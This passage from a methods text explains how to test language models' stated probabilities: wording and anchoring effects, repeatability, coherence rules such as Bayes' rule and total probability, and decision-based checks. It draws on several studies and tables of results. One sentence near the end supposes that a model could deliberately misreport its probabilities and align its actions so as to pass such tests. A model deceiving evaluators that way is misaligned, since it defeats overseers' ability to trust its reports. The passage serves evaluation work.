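A change in wording should change the answer when it changes the question's meaning, so not every effect of wording is an error. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang gave models a short description and a claim about it, then added a sentence that made the claim more or less likely. The models' estimates moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. When the added sentence began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and settings. Some reduction is reasonable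 because hearsay is weaker evidence, but the data don't show how large it should be.

Stated probabilities can also change with details of the prompt that should make no difference, such as the order of the questions. With Vitali and Banaji's questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at exactly 1 if it had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. If it made those estimates last, its median answer was 0.95. Question order affected people's answers less. The order of answer options also matters, as in the marble problems described earlier.

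An irrelevant number can also influence the answer. Jhang asked factual questions with numerical answers after mentioning a number from a random generator, which was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Qwen3-8B's estimates shifted by about 95 per cent of the distance between the two numbers, on a logarithmic scale. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed. A prompt for a frequency test should therefore avoid example figures. If it needs one to show the format, the tester can vary the figure on some items and check whether the answers shift with it.

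To measure the general effect of wording, the tester can ask some items in several equivalent ways. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses three wordings to separate errors that persist from those that change with the phrasing. Suppose three wordings of the archive question give 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The wording moves the answer by about 0.05, but the average of 0.40 is still 0.25 too high.

### Repeatable answers that are wrong

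A tester who gets nearly the same answer every time may be tempted to trust it. But repetition only measures the part of the error that changes between answers. If b is the part that stays the same and s is the standard deviation of repeated answers, the expected squared error of an average of k answers is

b² + s²/k.

Suppose the correct probability for the archive is 0.15, but the model's answers average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Averaging ten answers would reduce the typical error only from 0.251 to 0.250. An interval calculated from those ten answers would run from about 0.39 to 0.41, far from the correct value. Woodrow and Piech found the same pattern in their repeated runs.

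A model that learned a wrong association from its training text should make the same error repeatedly, because the association affects every answer. Its consistency is therefore weak evidence that its stated probabilities are correct. Agreement between different models is also weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same text.

Kamath and colleagues found that the models' answers to ProbCOPA items varied very little. Gemini 3's 30 answers varied less than the human ratings on all 210 items, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's did. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested separately, gave almost the same answer to an item each time.

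They tried several ways to change this on 30 of the items:

- At higher temperatures, models often began to produce endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's.
- Asking models to answer as different kinds of people had little effect.
- More reasoning didn't significantly change the median answer to any item.

Pooling the answers of all eight models came closer to the human distribution but still fell short.

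The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each set of human ratings came from at least 25 people and each set of model answers came from one model. One person asked 30 times might also give very similar answers. Low variation isn't a fault in itself in a frequency test, because the correct answer is a single number, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the variation to decide which answers to trust.

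The tester can check whether consistent answers deserve more trust by asking each question ten times and comparing the spread of the answers with their error. If questions with a small spread have errors as large as the rest, the spread does not help identify unreliable answers. The tester should make this comparison separately within each range of frequencies, since answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary and often have smaller errors too.

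## Testing whether a model's probabilities agree with each other and with its choices

Asking a model several related questions can reveal an error even when nobody has counted the frequencies in the text, whereas repeating one question shows only whether the answer changes. The rules of probability connect the answers to related questions. If a model gives 40 per cent as the share of notes with A that mention B, and 80 per cent as the share that don't, at least one figure is wrong because the two should add up to 100 per cent.

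A model's probabilities are coherent if they obey these rules. The main ones, with the numbers from the invented archive, are:

- Complements sum to one. P(B|A) + P(not B|A) = 0.15 + 0.85 = 1.
- A conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts. P(A and B) is 0.006, which is below both P(A) = 0.04 and P(B) = 0.09.
- Bayes' rule links the two conditionals. P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006, and P(B) × P(A|B) = 0.09 × 0.067 is also 0.006.
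- The law of total probability recovers the base rate. P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A) = 0.04 × 0.15 + 0.96 × 0.0875 = 0.09.

As in the test for swapped conditionals, the tester should ask for each probability in a separate conversation, and every question has to describe the same notes.

Some rules detect a given error much better than others. Suppose the model answers 0.40 for P(B|A) and gets everything else right. The law of total probability then gives 0.10 for P(B), close enough to the stated 0.09 that the gap could be rounding. Bayes' rule gives 0.04 × 0.40/0.09 = 0.18 for P(A|B), nearly three times the stated 0.067. When A is rare, P(B|A) contributes little to the total, so Bayes' rule is the better check on it.

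### An early test with human-like errors

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. Two of them were:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

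When people estimate the probabilities, sums like the first, which have as many plus terms as minus terms, tend to average about zero, while sums like the second, which have an extra plus term, come out too high. The models showed the same pattern.

One explanation is that people and models pull every probability towards 0.5. Suppose a model turns a true probability p into (10p + 1)/12. For the archive, it would answer 0.117 for P(A), 0.153 for P(B and not A) and 0.187 for P(A or B), when the correct values are 0.04, 0.084 and 0.124. The second sum is then 0.083 instead of zero. The first is still zero because the errors in its four terms cancel. Detecting this kind of compression therefore requires rules with unequal numbers of plus and minus terms.

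Within both families, the larger model came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

### The law of total probability in current models

Potash ran a harder test on seven models in October 2026. Each prompt contained a short set of records from which the model had to infer something unstated, such as whether a newspaper was careful or careless. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

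0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, then measured the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the total calculated from its other answers. A model that got all the parts right but answered 0.35 directly would have a gap of 0.20.

Other items used inspection logs for a machine with one of three faults, or claims with several linked parts. The names were invented so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Some versions gave every number, and others used only words such as "usually". Nearly all the correct probabilities had to be between 0.1 and 0.9, because the rule is too easy to satisfy near 0 and 1.

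Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash tested a subset of the items in three wordings. The persistent gap in the table is the typical size of the gap on those items after subtracting the variation between wordings.

| | Mean gap, log-odds | Mean gap, percentage points | Persistent gap, log-odds (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
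| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would shrink them, while Gemini's would largely remain. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most items and far off on a few. Its persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because the persistent gap is a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps more weight.

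The gaps were tiny when an item was a plain calculation with all the numbers supplied. Vague wording alone didn't widen them much, since six of the seven models had gaps of 0.04 to 0.11 on the verbal inspection logs. The gaps were largest on verbal items with linked claims, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they differ from the others in many other ways. Comparing three wordings of the same question is a better test, and the wording that led to more reasoning gave neither larger nor smaller gaps.

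Simpler checks found almost no incoherence. When Potash added up a model's probabilities for all the possible hidden states, the total was typically within 0.02 of 1. A tester who checked only whether complementary probabilities summed to 1 would have judged all seven models coherent.

Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this is unavoidable, because if the direct answer and the calculated total disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though the gap doesn't show which. On items with a gap above 0.5, the total was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini but only 28 per cent for Haiku. For every model, the total was closer on fewer than half of all items.

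The persistent results come from only 57 items. The prompts contained all the evidence, so the study tests how models combine information rather than what they learned in training.

### Splitting a population into parts

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, applied the law of total probability to descriptions of populations. They divided a population in two, divided each half again, and continued into finer groups. They asked models about the groups, weighted the answers by group size, and compared the totals from coarse and fine divisions.

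Suppose 60 per cent of the notes that mention A are about women and the rest are about men. If a model estimates that B appears in 20 per cent of these women's notes and 10 per cent of the men's, its estimate for all the notes that mention A should be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. If it gives 0.40 when asked for that overall figure directly, its estimates violate the law of total probability.

Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations in leading models across several kinds of problem. When they had models answer as members of the described groups, totals calculated from finer groups often matched data from real people better than direct answers about the whole population did. They call this the macro fallacy, and conclude that models contain information about subgroups that they don't reliably use in overall estimates. In the example, the total of 0.16 is close to the correct 0.15,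 while the direct answer is far off.

Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) ran a similar test in *Same Place, Different Answer*. They asked models for the populations of census tracts in Chicago and its suburbs, and of the smaller block groups that make up each tract. The block groups' populations must add up to the tract's. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the tract estimate and the sum of the block-group estimates differed by a median of 12.0 and 12.6 per cent respectively, about twice what random variation between answers would produce.

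In a larger study of 300 tracts, 60 had only one block group, so the tract and the block group were the same place. Three GPT models still gave populations 17 to 29 per cent lower when the prompt called the place a block group rather than a tract. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to move each estimate towards a typical size for that type of area.

A check based on the law of total probability can miss compression that affects every answer. If a model moves the probability for every subgroup the same proportion of the way towards one value, their weighted average moves by that proportion too. The law still holds if the model's answer for the whole population moves in the same way.

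Adding up the parts also improved accuracy in the census test. On tracts set aside for comparing methods, GPT-6.1 Sol's typical error was about 20 per cent when it was asked for a tract's population directly and 14 per cent when the researchers summed its estimates for the tract's block groups. Averaging twelve direct answers hardly helped. Potash found no general benefit from adding up the parts, perhaps because his prompts gave the same evidence for the whole and the parts, whereas a model asked about a smaller group can use knowledge that it doesn't use when asked about the larger one.

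When models gave the figures for a tract and its block groups in a single reply, the block-group figures added up almost perfectly to the tract's total. The models had divided a total among the block groups, often in proportion to land area, and the block-group estimates usually became less accurate. Coherence within one reply is therefore poor evidence of knowledge.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule also determines how far new evidence should move a probability. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using the token probabilities of models that had no instruction tuning. One text has a speaker name a favourite author, who could be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence x is a sentence in which the speaker prefers reading "social observers". For two authors c₁ and c₂, the expected update is

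ln[P(x|c₁)/P(x|c₂)],

and the observed update is

ln[P(c₁|x)/P(c₂|x)] − ln[P(c₁)/P(c₂)].

These two quantities are equal for a coherent model. The researchers' Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of authors or other categories. It was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about a hundred times as many parameters. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

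All the models updated too little, which the coefficient doesn't show because a correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. In Llama 3.1 8B, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by about three on average. The researchers couldn't explain this shortfall, but they found it was larger when the evidence sentence was improbable.

They chose a correlation because a model can have a small average gap between the two updates without having learned anything. If a model gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, so there would be no gap. Similarly, a model that always answers with the base rate satisfies the law of total probability and passes the test for swapped conditionals.

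These models had at most about 15 billion parameters, and the results concern token probabilities, so they provide little evidence about the probabilities a current model would state.

### Whether choices reveal more than the stated probability

A model's stated probabilities could be coherent and still have little to do with what it does. Yamin and colleagues asked whether a stated probability contains all the relevant information that shows up in the model's decisions. Suppose a model states a 0.30 chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients:

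| | Have the disease | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model diagnoses the disease | 20 | 20 |
| Model doesn't diagnose it | 10 | 50 |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But half of the patients the model diagnosed have the disease, compared with a sixth of the others, so its decisions distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same number. If the stated probability were a complete summary, the decision would add nothing:

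P(disease | stated probability, decision) = P(disease | stated probability).

This property is called conditional independence. Yamin and colleagues prove that it must hold for any agent that believes the probability it states and roughly pursues a goal, whatever that goal is. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. The tester does need to know which patients had the disease, but doesn't need a reference frequency.

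They used four medical tasks. Two came from real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes, and two from networks that an expert had built for fever and crying in children. For heart disease, they estimated probabilities from over 100,000 patient records and excluded any combination of patient characteristics with fewer than 100 patients. They then drew cases from 20 equal strata between 0 and 1. (With only 100 patients, chance error could put a case in the wrong stratum.)

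The researchers gave each model the 200 cases in each task five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried some information about the patient that the stated probability lacked. Adjusting the probabilities with a calibration curve didn't change this.

To measure how much the stated probability left out, the researchers trained one program to predict the disease from that probability alone and another from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

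| | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair as an average, but results varied a lot between tasks. On the heart disease task, the decision reduced the error by 10 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

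Part of the discrepancy may be random error. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the stated probability and the decision both come from the same stable estimate, but the stated probability varies from one answer to the next, the decision will add information because it is a second measurement of that estimate. Averaging many stated probabilities for each patient before running the test would reduce this effect.

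The researchers also tested whether a model shifts towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises. This clearly happened in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6 the results were compatible with such a shift but not conclusive, and in the remaining one, Llama on fever, the model failed the test.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a model holds the probability it states. A model that deliberately misreported its probabilities and chose its actions to match would pass as well.

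Finally, Yamin and colleagues tested the law of total probability by asking for the probability of disease with and without an extra fact about the patient. The models usually violated it by much more than a conventional program trained on the correct probabilities did. The models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

### Coherent but wrong, accurate but incoherent

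Probabilities must be coherent to be correct, but coherence is not enough to make them correct. The table shows two invented models' answers about the archive. The last row is the base rate of B that follows from the first three answers.

| | Correct | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of A | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B given A | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| B given not A | 0.0875 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
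| Base rate of B, as stated | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Base rate of B, as calculated | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.0925 |

Model P is perfectly coherent, but all its answers are badly wrong. Model Q violates the law of total probability even though none of its answers is off by more than 0.01. Its gap in log-odds is 0.09, about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's average in Potash's test. We should therefore expect small violations even from a good model, and a test that only counts violations would rank Q below P.

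In the census study, GPT-6.1 Sol's figure for one Chicago tract and the sum of its figures for the tract's block groups agreed to within about 4 per cent, but both were some 40 per cent too low. Grok's figure for the tract was within 4 per cent of the truth, but its figures for the block groups added up to 24 per cent less than that.

Removing an incoherence can still guarantee some improvement. Suppose a model states probabilities of 0.30 for B and 0.90 for its absence, which add up to 1.20. Subtracting 0.10 from each gives 0.20 and 0.80. If the correct values are 0.09 and 0.91, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.044 to 0.024. This drop of 0.02 would be the same for any correct values, because the subtraction is the smallest change that makes the answers coherent. But the second answer gets worse, and both are still wrong by 0.11.

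In a frequency test, coherence checks are most useful for pairs with too few notes to grade. A count of 0 in 20 notes can't show whether an answer of 0.10 is wrong, but a conflict between that answer and the model's answer to the reverse question shows that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. A conflict can also reveal that the model swapped the two conditionals or gave a zero that contradicts its other answers. A tester who already asks for P(B|A) and P(B) needs to add only P(A) and P(A|B) to apply Bayes' rule. Before using the size of a conflict to flag doubtful answers, the tester should check, on pairs with enough notes to grade, that larger conflicts go with larger errors for that model.
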